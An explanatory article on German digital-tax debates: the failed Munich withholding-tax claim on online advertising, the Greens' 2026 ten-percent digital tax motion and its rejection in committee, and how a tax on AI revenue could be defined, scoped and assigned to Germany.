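Before the Greens proposed a digital tax in 2026, tax auditors in Munich had already tried to use existing law to tax what Google and other foreign platforms earned from German advertisers. Companies learned of the attempt in late 2018. The auditors relied on an old rule about licence fees and sent their demands to the advertisers.

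### The withholding tax on online advertising

When a German company pays a foreign one for the use of a copyright, a patent or specialised know-how, it must hold back 15 percent of the payment and send it to the tax authority. The foreign company owes this withholding tax, but the German customer is liable if it fails to send the money. The rule applies even if the foreign company has no permanent establishment in Germany, which made it attractive to the auditors.

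Advertising is normally a service, and the rule does not cover services. The auditors argued that a company advertising on Google was really paying to use Google's algorithms to get a more prominent place. *Bayerische Digitalsteuer* (2019), the Bundesregierung's reply to questions from the FDP, repeats a press report that a company spending €10 million on search advertising would have owed about €1.5 million, which the auditors expected it to recover from Google.

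Advertisers would have had difficulty withholding the tax because they had paid the platforms in full years before. The Munich tax office was demanding tax for 2012 and 2013, according to *Quellenbesteuerung von Online-Werbebuchungen gemäß § 50a EstG* (2019), by the digital industry association BVDW.

Many contracts also contained a "gross-up" clause, which entitles the platform to the agreed price free of any tax. With a surcharge that Germany adds to income tax, the rate was 15.825 percent. To leave the platform with €10 million, the customer's total cost had to be

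€10 million / (1 − 0.15825) = €11.88 million.

The tax therefore came to about 18.8 percent of the agreed price, according to *Quellensteuer auf Onlinewerbung* (2019), a client note from the law firm P+P Pöllath + Partners. Tax treaties usually let only the platform's home country tax this income, so the platform could apply for a refund, but the German customer could not, even if it had borne the whole cost.

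The BVDW thought that treaty exemptions would leave the state with paperwork and hardly any revenue. However, P+P Pöllath + Partners reported that the authorities often rejected applications for these exemptions because the foreign company did not have enough real business activity of its own. The state would collect more if the authorities refused the exemptions, but much of the money would come from German advertisers.

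On 12 March 2019, the day the EU's finance ministers dropped their digital tax, German federal and state tax officials began a three-day meeting at which they gave up the Munich theory. The Bayerisches Finanzministerium's *FÜRACKER* (2019) announced the result on 14 March. It added that Bavarian tax offices already had orders to keep the cases open so that advertisers would not have to pay in the meantime.

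The federal finance ministry confirmed the decision in a letter of 3 April, which PwC's *Final confirmation* summarises. The ministry found that advertisers pay platforms for a service, not for a temporary transfer of rights or for know-how. The letter applied to all open cases. The government said it knew of no foreign digital company that had reimbursed a German customer, but it also had no figures on how often Bavaria had demanded the tax.

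The letter deals only with advertising, so someone could try the same argument on payments for AI, though it would probably fail for ordinary use. The BVDW cites a 2017 ministry letter on software, under which a company does not exploit a program in Germany merely by using its results commercially. An insurer that uses a model's answers to process claims is in much the same position. A company that pays for the right to copy a model and resell it would be closer to falling under the licence rule.

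### What the Greens proposed

In October 2025, the Greens' parliamentary group called for a levy on advertising revenue only, in *Digitalabgabe für Werbeumsätze einführen*. The Left's parliamentary group followed in November with *Digitalkonzerne endlich besteuern!*, a position paper on taxing digital corporations. On 14 April 2026, the Greens' *Big Tech fair besteuern* also called for a tax, replacing their earlier levy proposal and extending the base beyond advertising revenue.

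This motion asked the government to draft a tax of 10 percent on German revenue from the following services:

- online advertising
- platforms that bring users together, including marketplaces and app stores
- cloud infrastructure and "selected" digital infrastructure services
- trade in user data and other ways of making money from data

Only corporate groups with at least €750 million of worldwide revenue and at least €50 million of German revenue from these services would pay. The tax would end once a European or international solution took effect. The Greens wanted to spend the proceeds from the advertising part of the tax on media and culture but did not reserve the rest for any purpose, so a government could have used it for retraining.

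The European Commission's 2018 draft does not cover cloud infrastructure, and the Commission's theory would hardly justify taxing it. A cloud provider earns its money by renting out its own machines, whatever its customers contribute. The Greens wanted to tax it for a different reason. They saw no quick way to stop the dominant digital groups from moving profits abroad, so they wanted to cover as many of these groups' businesses as possible. This reasoning could also support a tax on AI revenue, provided that AI developers had profits to move.

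### Which AI services the tax would reach

The motion does not mention AI or define cloud infrastructure. That term usually means rented servers, storage and networks, as opposed to finished software that people use over the internet. Under that definition, the tax would treat AI income in Germany roughly as follows.

| Source of income | Taxable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Servers rented to a company that runs its own model | Yes | Cloud infrastructure |
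| A model sold through a cloud provider, with computing included | Unclear | One price covers infrastructure and software |
| Access to a model sold by its developer and charged per token | Unclear | Depends on which infrastructure services the law selects |
| Chatbot subscriptions | Probably not | Finished software |
| AI functions in office software | Probably not | Finished software |
| Advertising in a free chatbot | Yes | Online advertising |
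| An app store's commission on a chatbot subscription | Yes | Platform revenue, but only the commission counts |
| An insurer's premiums, if it uses AI to process claims | No | The insurer sells no listed service |

The unclear cases matter most, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from access charged per token. A developer with €400 million of such revenue in Germany would owe €40 million if the law classed that access as infrastructure, and nothing otherwise. The last item on the Greens' list, making money from data, adds to the doubt. A tax office might argue that it covers selling a model trained on users' conversations, although the customer pays for the model's answers and never receives the data.

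The boundary would also affect customers' choices. A German company can rent servers and run a freely available model on them, or it can pay a developer by the token to run a similar model. If the tax covered only the first option, it would favour developers that sell closed models over companies that run open ones themselves.

German AI developers could be worse off than their American rivals. If cloud revenue counts as German when the customer is in Germany, the tax would raise costs for a German developer that rents servers from a large American group, but not for an American developer that rents the same servers in the United States. If the German developer spends 48 cents of each euro of revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, and the cloud provider passes on the whole tax, the developer's costs would rise by 5.3 cents per euro of revenue. This would work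 against Wildberger's aim of building a domestic AI industry.

### Why 10 percent?

The Greens chose a rate more than three times as high as the Commission's because the groups they wanted to tax are very profitable. They put the average margin at about 40 percent in 2025, so a tax of 10 percent of revenue would take 25 percent of profit. They added the 3.4 percent that these groups supposedly pay already, which brought the total close to the 28.6 percent that companies in Germany pay on average.

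This calculation holds only for a group that earns all its German revenue from the listed services, has a 40 percent margin and absorbs the tax. If only half of the revenue is taxable, as could happen at a company that also sells phones or software licences, the tax equals 12.5 percent of profit at the same margin. If all revenue is taxable and the margin is 10 percent, the tax equals the entire profit. At Anthropic's margin of about 8.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, it would equal almost 120 percent of profit.

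### The 3.4 percent estimate

The figure of 3.4 percent comes from the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, an alliance that campaigns for a fairer tax system and whose members include trade unions, churches and NGOs. The Greens cite its 2025 yearbook, *Jahrbuch Steuergerechtigkeit* (Jirmann and Trautvetter, 2025), which estimated that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft paid about €400 million in tax on more than €13 billion of profit earned in Germany. These rounded totals give a rate of about 3.1 percent, and the yearbook puts the rate at 3 to 4 percent since 2021.

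At a normal tax rate of about 30 percent, €400 million of tax corresponds to roughly €1.3 billion of taxable profit, so the €13 billion cannot be the profit that the groups' German companies declared. The network assigns the other nine tenths to Germany, but tax law assigns most of it to other countries. In an earlier edition, Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit (2024) put the tax at about €330 million and placed the German word for "earned" in quotation marks.

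An analyst can make such an estimate by applying a group's worldwide profit margin to its German sales, and the network presumably did something similar. A group that sells €10 billion of services in Germany and has a 40 percent margin would have an estimated German profit of €4 billion. If its German subsidiaries work on a cost-plus basis, declare €450 million of profit and pay 30 percent tax on it, the tax is €135 million, or 3.4 percent of the €4 billion.

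The estimate shows how little tax Germany receives compared with the business these groups do there. But it does not mean that they pay a special rate of 3.4 percent, or that the remaining profit goes untaxed. Jirmann and Trautvetter put the groups' average worldwide tax rate at 16 percent. The dispute is over how much of the profit Germany should be able to tax, and a method based on sales already favours the customers' country.

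Politicians have used the 3.4 percent estimate loosely. In the Bundestag, Doris Achelwilm of the Left applied it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, although it covered Apple and not Amazon. Trautvetter, Jirmann and Alka (2026), in *Jahrbuch Steuergerechtigkeit 2026*, give 3.2 percent for five American corporate groups in 2025. The Greens and the Left were still citing 3.4 percent in June 2026.

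The argument does not apply to AI developers with small profits. At Anthropic's recent profit margin of about 1.4 percent, the sales method would attribute €14 million of profit to €1 billion of German revenue. Taxing that profit at 30 percent would raise about €4 million, whereas the Greens' tax would raise €100 million if it covered all of the revenue.

### The debate and the votes

The Bundestag debated the motion for half an hour on 15 April 2026. Karoline Otte, who opened for the Greens, said the tax could raise up to €19 billion a year, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026). At a rate of 10 percent, that would require €190 billion of taxable revenue. If the four groups made €13 billion of profit, the network's figure, at the Greens' own margin of 40 percent, their German revenue was only about €33 billion. Taxing all of it at 10 percent would raise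 €3.3 billion. Amazon and other companies would also pay, but they would have to pay almost five times as much as the four groups for the total to reach €19 billion.

Mechthilde Wittmann of the CDU/CSU argued that platforms would pass the tax on to advertisers, traders and consumers, so that small and medium-sized companies would pay for a measure aimed at large ones. Her colleague Oliver Pöpsel warned that an exporting country would suffer from American countermeasures. Both objections are stronger at a rate of 10 percent than at 3 percent, because a seller must raise its price by 11 percent to recover the whole of a 10 percent tax.

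Jörn König of the AfD also expected consumers to pay. He added VAT to the proposed tax and complained that the state would take 29 percent of revenue. But VAT is charged on top of the seller's revenue. On a sale of €100 before VAT, the customer pays €119, of which the state receives €29, or 24 percent. König's objection that a tax on revenue ignores a company's ability to pay was stronger.

The SPD was more sympathetic to the idea. Parsa Marvi said a digital tax could work if it was well targeted, spared smaller companies and formed part of an international effort, even if Germany might have to start alone. But he named only advertising, user data and platforms that connect users. These are the services on the Commission's 2018 list, which also left out cloud infrastructure, so an SPD version might drop the part of the Greens' tax closest to AI.

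His colleague Martin Rabanus did mention AI, complaining that AI systems rework journalism and that large platforms make money from the result almost for free. He wanted the proceeds of the tax to go to the media and did not connect it with jobs. Wildberger had answered deputies' questions in the chamber that day but did not speak in this debate.

The Left supported the motion but wanted the tax to start at €250 million of worldwide revenue, a third of the Greens' threshold. Its parliamentary group had made its own proposal in *Steuergerechtigkeit im digitalen Zeitalter*. The lower threshold would raise little extra from the American giants, which far exceed both limits, and would mainly extend the tax to medium-sized groups. A European cloud company with €300 million of revenue would owe nothing under the Greens' plan but could owe €6 million on €60 million of German sales under the Left's.

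In the finance committee's vote on 24 June, the CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD rejected the motion, and the Greens and the Left supported it. Five other committees voted the same way that day. The CDU/CSU and the AfD raised legal objections, and the AfD said Germany had a spending problem rather than a revenue problem. The SPD shared the motion's aim but did not want to rush, according to the Bundestag committee's report. Coalition parties normally vote together, so the SPD's vote is weak evidence of whether it would support a digital tax proposed by the government.

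The Greens' motion calls for a tax on revenue, but according to the committee report, they said Germany could levy it on digital groups' profits under corporation tax law. Taxing profits would bring back the problems that a revenue tax is meant to avoid.

In April, the plenary referred the motion to the committees without voting on its substance. The finance committee then voted to recommend rejecting it. The plenary makes the final decision, and the three parties opposed to the motion hold a large majority there. Even if the plenary adopted the motion, it would only be asking the government to draft a law.

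## Which AI revenues could be taxed and who would pay

The Greens' motion did not mention AI, but the party has since called for an AI tax. On 2 December it proposed one for international tech groups to fund education or the social insurance funds, as *Grüne wollen Tech-Konzerne mit KI-Steuer belegen* (2026) reported. Lars Klingbeil, the SPD finance minister, wants a review of the proposals made in the coalition, according to Jirmann and Hauser. His ministry would first have to decide what counts as AI revenue.

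Other governments are also struggling to define what they would tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

A law could start by defining which companies it taxes. A bill by the US senator Bernie Sanders would tax "AI trades or businesses" with more than $200 million in gross receipts from such activities, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. The definition includes AI data centres and clearly covers a company like Anthropic, but a tax on revenue would also need a rule for determining how much of Microsoft's revenue comes from AI.

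The technology is also hard to define. The EU's AI Act defines "AI system" broadly enough to cover much of the software that recommends films or detects card fraud. Its narrower term, "general-purpose AI model", better fits the models behind chatbots, but it does not determine which payments are for the model.

Digital taxes and platform levies avoid much of this because they apply to the revenue of specified services, as BVDW (2026) points out. A German AI tax could also list the revenues it covers, and the main candidates are four kinds of income.

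### Subscriptions and metered access

Payments for the model itself are the easiest to identify. The company that sells the subscription or bills for tokens would owe the tax, and it already records the price. None of the digital taxes in force clearly covers this income. Germany's film levy comes closest because it takes a percentage of what foreign services earn from German subscribers.

The law would still have to define who the seller is. A German company can buy access to Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service. If Amazon charges €100 and passes €80 on to Anthropic, either Amazon owes tax on the full €100 or each company owes tax on what it keeps. The Commission's 2018 rule for advertising networks would suggest taxing Amazon on the full €100.

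Some proposals tax tokens instead of revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill that would spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, which is close to the trades and care work Wildberger mentioned. If such a tax were a fixed amount per token, it would raise the prices of cheap models by the largest percentage. A charge of €0.10 per million tokens adds 1 percent to the price of a model that costs €10 per million and 20 percent to the price of one that costs €0.50. *Position* (2026) therefore has the better design, a percentage of the customer's token bill, which is effectively a tax on AI revenue.

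Customers could avoid the tax by running AI themselves. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that a tax on purchased access could encourage companies to develop AI internally, though they think a low rate would tempt few companies that only use AI as a tool. A customer with a €1 million token bill would save at most about €31,000 a year by avoiding a 3 percent tax, which is less than one engineer costs. At a 10 percent rate, a bank that spends €50 million could save €5.6 million, enough to pay for a whole team.

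### Cloud computing sold for AI

If the tax covered computing power, the cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, would owe it. They know which machines a customer rents but not always whether the customer uses them for AI, because the chips that run a chatbot can also simulate the weather or the flow of air around a car.

The Greens propose taxing all cloud infrastructure, which would remove the need to determine which revenues come from AI. Faivre and Cen note that a base as broad as all cloud computing is easier to administer but may include activity unrelated to AI.

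US senator Ron Wyden has suggested a gross receipts tax on the operators of American data centres, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. A German version would tax data centres in Germany but miss models that serve German customers from Ireland or the United States. It would therefore favour companies that run their models abroad, which conflicts with the aims of a minister who wants more of the AI industry in Germany.

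A tax on cloud sales also misses computing that companies do on their own machines. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so there is no sale to tax, while a smaller developer that rents servers from Google would probably bear part of the tax through higher prices.

### Advertising and commissions inside chatbots

The French, Italian and Spanish digital taxes already cover advertising targeted at a chatbot's users, and Austria's covers online advertising in general. The company that sells the advertising would owe the tax. It can separate this income from subscription income because advertisers pay under separate contracts.

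A special AI tax would require a distinction between AI revenues and other digital revenues, which a digital services tax does not need. For example, Google shows advertisements next to AI-written answers in its search engine. If lawmakers taxed only chatbot advertising, they would have to decide whether to include these advertisements, whereas existing digital services taxes apply to them either way.

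Commissions are equally easy to identify but yield little tax per user. If a merchant pays a 5 percent commission on a €400 bicycle, the chatbot's operator earns €20 and owes 60 cents in tax at a rate of 3 percent. A user would have to buy €4,000 of goods through the chatbot to generate €6 in tax, the same amount as a €200 subscription.

### Software that contains AI

Cornelißen expects almost all software to contain an AI model within a few years and predicts a permanent dispute over which software counts as AI. Software companies would owe the tax, and thousands of German firms could be liable if the law had no threshold.

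AI revenue is hard to isolate when a company sells AI together with other software. Suppose an office suite with word processing, email, spreadsheets and an AI assistant costs €30 per user a month before VAT. The taxable part depends on how the law splits that price.

| How the law finds the AI part | Taxable part of the €30 | Tax at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time spent with the assistant (10%) | €3 | €0.09 |
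| Difference from the price of a suite without AI (€22) | €8 | €0.24 |
| Proportion of separate prices (€24 for the suite, €16 for the assistant) | €12 | €0.36 |
| The whole price | €30 | €0.90 |

Working time is the nearest equivalent to the viewing time used for the film levy, but it is a poor measure of AI's value. An assistant that finishes a letter in ten seconds instead of half an hour is worth more to the customer but takes less time, so improving the product would shrink the taxable part of the revenue.

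The two methods that compare prices depend on a price list the seller controls. The company could raise the price of the suite without AI to €29, or stop selling it. Taxing the whole price prevents this but also taxes email and spreadsheets, which offices were buying before AI was added. The law could instead count a fixed share of the price of any suite with an assistant, say 20 percent, as AI revenue, which would be arbitrary but predictable.

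The law could instead tax a product only if AI is its main purpose. The provider of a €20 chatbot subscription would then owe 60 cents in tax, while Microsoft would owe nothing on a similar assistant inside its office suite. This rule would be simple to apply, but it would favour companies that already sell other software over OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

### Repeated taxation along the chain

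A single product can involve several of these sales. Suppose a cloud provider charges a model developer €50 for computing. The developer uses it to sell a software firm €100 of model access, and the software firm sells the finished product to a customer for €200. The table shows a 3 percent tax under three rules, assuming prices don't change.

| Company | Revenue | Tax on every sale | Tax on the final sale only | Tax on every sale, minus earlier tax |
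|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | €50 | €1.50 | €0 | €1.50 |
| Model developer | €100 | €3.00 | €0 | €1.50 |
| Software firm | €200 | €6.00 | €6.00 | €3.00 |
| Total | | €10.50 | €6.00 | €6.00 |

Suppose three separate companies provide the data centre, the model and the software for a service that sells for €200 before they pass on any tax. A 3 percent tax on every sale would take €10.50, or 5.25 percent of that final price. If each company passed on its whole tax, including the tax in its suppliers' prices, the customer would pay €211.02. A group that owned all three parts would make only one outside sale and owe €6, so the tax would give Google or Microsoft an advantage over separate companies doing the same work.

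*Position* recommends taxing only final AI services, to avoid discouraging AI development. The developer would then have to know how each customer uses its model. An insurer that processes claims with the model is a final customer, while a software firm that builds a product on it is not, and one company can do both through a single account. The rule also depends on taxing the software firm's product. If the law exempted the developer because its sale is not final and the software firm because its product is ordinary software, nobody would pay tax on the €200.

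A credit for earlier tax avoids that problem. The software firm subtracts the €3 its supplier was charged and the developer subtracts €1.50, so each company pays 3 percent of what it adds to the price. If the software firm is exempt, the treasury still collects the €3 charged on the developer's sale.

The credit also treats domestic and foreign developers equally. When an American developer rents its servers in the United States, Germany collects nothing from the cloud provider, so the developer has no credit and owes the full €3. The total is still €6. The credit adds paperwork, because every invoice must show the tax on AI services separately, much as it does for VAT. Austria similarly limits repeated taxation by letting advertising companies deduct what they pay to others in the chain.

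### Which companies a threshold would catch

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably exceed the Greens' thresholds of €750 million in worldwide revenue and €50 million in taxable German revenue under any definition of taxable revenue that includes subscriptions and tokens. If Germany provided just 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $170 million.

Google and Microsoft easily exceed the worldwide limit, but their taxable German revenue depends on how the law treats bundles. If the office suite above had one million German users, splitting the price by working time would give €36 million of taxable revenue a year, and a seller with no other AI income in Germany would owe nothing. Splitting it by separate prices would give €144 million of taxable revenue and a tax of €4.32 million.

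*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, while Alphabet, Microsoft and other large companies profit from selling AI infrastructure and products that distribute AI. A tax on the revenues that are easiest to measure would therefore fall mostly on the least profitable companies. To reach the more profitable ones, the tax would have to cover revenues from cloud computing, advertising or bundled software.

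SAP, the German business software company, would be the European company most exposed to a broad tax. It has more than €30 billion of annual revenue and builds AI into its products, so a tax on software containing AI could apply to a large part of its German business. If the tax covered only model subscriptions and metered access, SAP would owe little directly but might pay more for the models it buys.

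Black Forest Labs would almost certainly stay below the worldwide revenue limit, and Mistral would owe nothing while its annual revenue remained under €750 million. With a limit of $200 million, as in Sanders's bill, growing European developers would become liable much sooner. An allowance like the British one would reduce the jump in tax when a developer passed the limit.

### Objections from economists and industry

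The experts Kipper interviewed for ntv warned that an AI tax would fail to address the cause of the welfare state's crisis, threaten small and medium-sized companies and stifle Germany's competitiveness. Birgit Janik, head of tax at the e-commerce association bevh, said a tax on the use of AI would in effect tax progress and productivity, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026). The internet industry association eco (2026) had objected to the SPD's ideas on similar grounds.

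Wildberger spoke of taxing sales, not use, but customers would bear the tax to the extent that sellers raised prices to cover it. The harm would depend on the customer. A manufacturer that buys AI subscriptions for 200 employees at €50 a month each spends €120,000 a year. If the sellers passed on a 3 percent tax in full, the manufacturer would pay about €3,700 more. That is 0.03 percent of its labour costs if each employee costs €60,000 a year, hardly enough to determine whether it can compete abroad. A 10 percent tax would add about €13,300.

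A small software firm that builds on someone else's model would be much worse off. In the chain example, suppose the firm makes €10 of profit on its €200 sale and cannot raise its price. If every sale were taxed and its suppliers passed on their tax in full, it would pay €4.69 more for model access and €6 in tax of its own, which together exceed its profit. A threshold that exempted the firm would save it the €6, but the higher price of model access would still take almost half of its profit. The warning about small and medium-sized companies is therefore convincing for firms that resell AI but weak for most firms that only use it.

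The objection about the cause is stronger, because Germany's population is ageing and its pension and health funds would need more money even if nobody lost a job to AI. A modest tax on AI sales would not fix that.

Julia Jirmann, a tax adviser at Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, rejects the AI tax from the other political direction. In her debate with Hauser, she calls for an excess-profits tax, a tax on billionaires and effective international rules against profit shifting. An excess-profits tax applies only to profit above a normal return. If a company has invested €10 billion and the law treats an 8 percent return as normal, the tax applies to €1.2 billion of a €2 billion profit. A company with a loss owes nothing. This tax would fit Alphabet's and Microsoft's finances far better than a tax on revenue, and Anthropic would owe nothing in a quarter like its third quarter of 2026.

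Germany can apply Jirmann's excess-profits tax only to profit it has the right to tax. A German sales-support subsidiary that earns a small markup on its costs has no excess profit, even if the group as a whole is very profitable. The tax therefore depends on the international rules Jirmann also demands, and even these might not be enough. Rules that stop a group from moving American profit to a tax haven could return that profit to the United States without giving Germany a share.

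*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) supports the case for taxing revenue rather than profit. In its model, a levy on AI revenue captures some of the surplus that AI generates, while ordinary corporation tax has almost no base. The levy reduces output if the rate is high enough. The result depends on the assumption that AI will generate a large surplus, which the developers' accounts do not yet show.

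### Employers that save labour

Max Hauser, an editor at Surplus, replies to Jirmann that an AI tax makes sense if it is a tax on automation. Hauser is defending a different tax from Wildberger's. Ramzanali lists the two separately, with AI companies and their business customers paying an AI revenue tax and employers paying automation taxes, such as a charge on layoffs.

A tax on AI services could miss most of what firms save by using AI. Cornelißen imagines a law firm that shrinks from 60 people to 20. If each employee costs €60,000 a year, the firm saves €2.4 million. Suppose it spends €400,000 of this on AI services. A 3 percent tax on those services raises €12,000, or 0.5 percent of the saving. Even if the AI provider passes on the whole tax through higher prices, the law firm's profit rises by almost €2 million.

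A tax on AI sales affects employers only by raising the price of AI, and it applies equally to employers that replace people with AI and those that use it to help people work. Faivre and Cen consider a payroll tax the most natural substitute for lost contributions but see no obvious way to measure the "pay" of an AI worker. Taxing profits is more practical, though it also burdens companies whose profits have nothing to do with AI. Faivre and Cen see some value in taxing AI use because it makes replacing people slightly more expensive, but a 3 percent tax would not have changed the law firm's decision.

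Cornelißen's levy on wages plus profits would still apply to money that shifts from wages to profits. If the law firm made €1 million of profit before the change, its value creation would fall from €4.6 million to €4.2 million. At an illustrative rate of 2 percent, the levy would fall only from €92,000 to €84,000, while contributions tied to wages would fall by two thirds. Cornelißen would also allow deductions for retraining.

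Cornelißen would not exempt firms for having few employees, because the law firm could then escape the levy by dismissing people. The levy also would not depend on how many jobs a firm has recently cut. If it did, the smaller workforce would count as normal after a few years, and a start-up that had never employed many people would never pay. Cornelißen concedes that large companies would also pay for job losses that others cause.

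According to two expert reports cited by the Bundestag's research service, a levy on value creation would probably help employment in the short run, but heavier charges on domestic profits and investment could later harm competitiveness, productivity and growth.

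## How AI revenue could be assigned to Germany

Cornelißen's levy would fall on companies that operate in Germany, so their location would usually be clear. A tax on AI sales would also cover sellers abroad, so it needs a sourcing rule to determine which country revenue is earned in. Under most such rules, revenue from a private subscriber who lives in Berlin would count as German, but the rules differ on revenue from companies with staff in several countries and from software firms that build on someone else's model. Germany could borrow its rule from the Commission's 2018 draft, VAT law or Amount A.

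### Device location in the 2018 draft

The European Commission's draft assigned revenue to the country where people used their devices, regardless of where the customer paid from. The seller would have determined the country from the device's IP address, or by a more accurate method if it had one.

The draft then divided a company's worldwide revenue from each taxed service among countries. It divided advertising revenue according to how many times advertisements appeared on devices in each country, and marketplace revenue according to how many users in each country completed a transaction. For other platforms, which often charge a subscription, it used the number of account holders. An account belonged to the country where the user had opened it, even if that was years earlier.

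The draft would not have taxed chatbot subscriptions, but a German law could apply the same formula to them. The formula would assign revenue by each country's share of accounts, regardless of what users pay. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million accounts, of which 1 million cost €200 a year and the rest are free. Germany has 500,000 accounts, including 100,000 paid ones. German customers pay €20 million, but Germany has 5 percent of all accounts, so the formula assigns it €10 million of the €200 million total. Counting free users makes little sense for subscriptions, though it made some sense for social networks, whose free users attract advertisers.

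### Customer location in VAT law

VAT is based on what customers pay. The EU's VAT Directive assigns an electronic service sold to a private customer to the country where the customer lives, wherever they use it. The EU's implementing regulation normally requires the seller to hold two matching pieces of evidence of the customer's location, such as the billing address, IP address, bank account location or SIM card country code. Sellers that use the One Stop Shop must keep their records for ten years.

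A service sold to a business is assigned to the country where that business has its seat. If a branch in another country, with its own staff and equipment, receives the service for its own needs, the service is assigned to the branch's country instead. The seller usually identifies a business customer by its VAT number. An Irish company that sells to German businesses reports each customer's VAT number and the total amount to the Irish tax authority.

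### Place of use under Amount A

The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* has separate rules for assigning each category of revenue to a country. It assigns online advertising revenue to the viewer's country. Revenue from digital content, and from any service without a rule of its own, goes to the country where the customer uses it. Revenue from a chatbot subscription would therefore go to the country of use whether the subscription counted as a service or as content, which avoids a dispute that the 2018 draft left open.

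Companies must use a "reliable method" that reflects differences in price and quantity between countries, so counting accounts would not be enough. Evidence can qualify if the company relies on it in its own business or to meet a legal duty, so VAT records might qualify where they indicate the place of use. A company may use a fallback formula only after searching for better evidence and finding none. It must then exclude countries where it could not reasonably have earned anything, for example because the law there bars it from selling.

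The three models can assign very different amounts of commission revenue to Germany. Suppose a Dutch shop sells one bicycle to each of 99 German customers through a chatbot and pays the chatbot's operator €20 per sale, or €1,980 in total. VAT law treats the shop as the operator's customer, so it assigns the whole amount to the Netherlands. Amount A splits such commissions equally between the buyer's and the seller's countries, so it assigns €990 to Germany. The 2018 draft counts each user once. If the shop and its customers were the operator's only users, 99 out of 100 would be German, and the draft would assign Germany about €1,960.

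### Three AI sales compared

The table applies each model to three other sales. It assumes that every account costs the same, which removes the distortion from free users.

| Sale | Revenue | German part by customer location (VAT) | German part by account (2018 draft) | German part by place of use (Amount A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber in Berlin who spends a quarter of the year in Spain | €200 | €200 | €200, or €0 if she opened the account in Spain | €150 to €200 |
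| 10,000 licences bought in Munich, 4,000 of them for staff in Germany | €2.4 million | €2.4 million | €0.96 million to €2.4 million | €0.96 million |
| Model access for a Dutch software firm with 60 percent of its users in Germany | €1 million | €0 | €0 | €0 or €600,000 |

The subscriber in Berlin has a German billing address and bank account, so an occasional Spanish IP address does not change the result for VAT. The account rule would assign her to the country where she signed up. If she did so as an exchange student in Madrid, she would remain a Spanish user after moving home. A strict rule based on use would assign €50 of revenue to Spain, but at a rate of 3 percent the tax would be €1.50, hardly enough to justify tracking her location. Amount A would probably let the company rely on her billing address instead.

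The Munich company pays €240 a year for each licence and has 4,000 users in Germany and 6,000 in five neighbouring countries. Under the VAT model, all the seller's revenue from these licences would count as German, even if the company later charges its foreign subsidiaries for their share. A 3 percent tax would then raise €72,000, compared with €28,800 under a rule based on use. The account rule could produce either amount. If the IT department in Munich opens all the accounts, they all count as German, but if employees open their own, only 4,000 do.

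The European Commission evidently saw that a device's location was a poor guide to where a business customer was based. Its separate 2018 proposal on digital presence, in the version on EUmonitor, assigned business contracts to the country where the customer was resident for corporate tax. An American customer with a permanent establishment in Germany also counted as German.

A rule based on the customer's seat would give companies a reason to move their purchasing abroad. If the seller passed on the whole 3 percent tax, the Munich company would pay about €74,000 more a year, and it might avoid this by having its Vienna subsidiary sign the contract. Germany would also receive nothing when a company in Paris bought licences for 2,000 employees in Germany. Some of these errors would cancel out, but nobody knows whether Germany would gain or lose overall.

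The Dutch firm is harder to classify. For VAT, it is a Dutch business customer, so the developer's €1 million does not count as German revenue. Under Amount A, revenue from licensing intellectual property that supports a service belongs to the country where people use that service, which would give Germany €600,000. But if model access is itself a service, the Dutch firm is arguably the user, and Germany's share would be zero. The convention classifies a sale by its substance, not its legal form, which may support treating the Germans as the users but does not settle the matter.

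The VAT model could put a German firm at a disadvantage if it sold the same product as the Dutch firm and bought the same amount of model access. The developer would owe tax only on its sale to the German firm. If the developer passed on the full tax, the German firm would pay about €31,000 more for access worth €1 million. Germany could correct this by also taxing the finished product, but a threshold of €750 million in worldwide revenue would exempt the Dutch firm. A rule based on the final users would treat the two firms alike.

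### What sellers already know

For private customers in the EU, sellers already hold almost all the information that a tax based on customer location would require. The main exception is subscriptions bought through an app store. The store normally counts as the seller for VAT, so it holds the evidence of customers' locations, and the developer would need to get a breakdown of sales by country from it.

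Sellers have each business customer's VAT number and the amount billed. These show which customers are German, but not where the customers' employees work or whether the service is AI. A One Stop Shop return doesn't separate AI from other services either. Sellers would have to mark AI products in their billing systems under any sourcing rule.

A rule based on use would require new information. IP addresses are a poor guide to where users are, because many companies route their employees' traffic through a central network. If the Munich company's network connects to the internet in Frankfurt, all 10,000 users appear to be in Germany. If an American company routes its German employees' traffic through Virginia, those employees would not be counted in Germany.

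The customer could instead use its payroll to work out how many licences it uses in each country and tell the seller once a year. The OECD convention accepts evidence that a third party has collected for its own purposes, and payroll records seem to qualify. This would also be less intrusive than tracking users' devices. The 2018 draft limited companies to data that showed the user's country without identifying the user.

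Payroll data would not help with metered access when no employee is involved. If a German insurer has an AI agent process claims overnight on a rented server in Dublin, the request comes from a device in Ireland, the customer is German and the claimants may live anywhere. Of these locations, only the customer's is easy for both sides to establish.

Resellers create the largest gap in information about where customers are. About 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If Amazon buys model access and resells it to a hospital in Hamburg, Amazon knows the hospital's location, but Anthropic may know only what Amazon tells it. Making Amazon liable for the tax on that sale would be simplest. If the law taxed Anthropic instead, Amazon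 would have to report its German sales to Anthropic, which competes with it to sell the same models.

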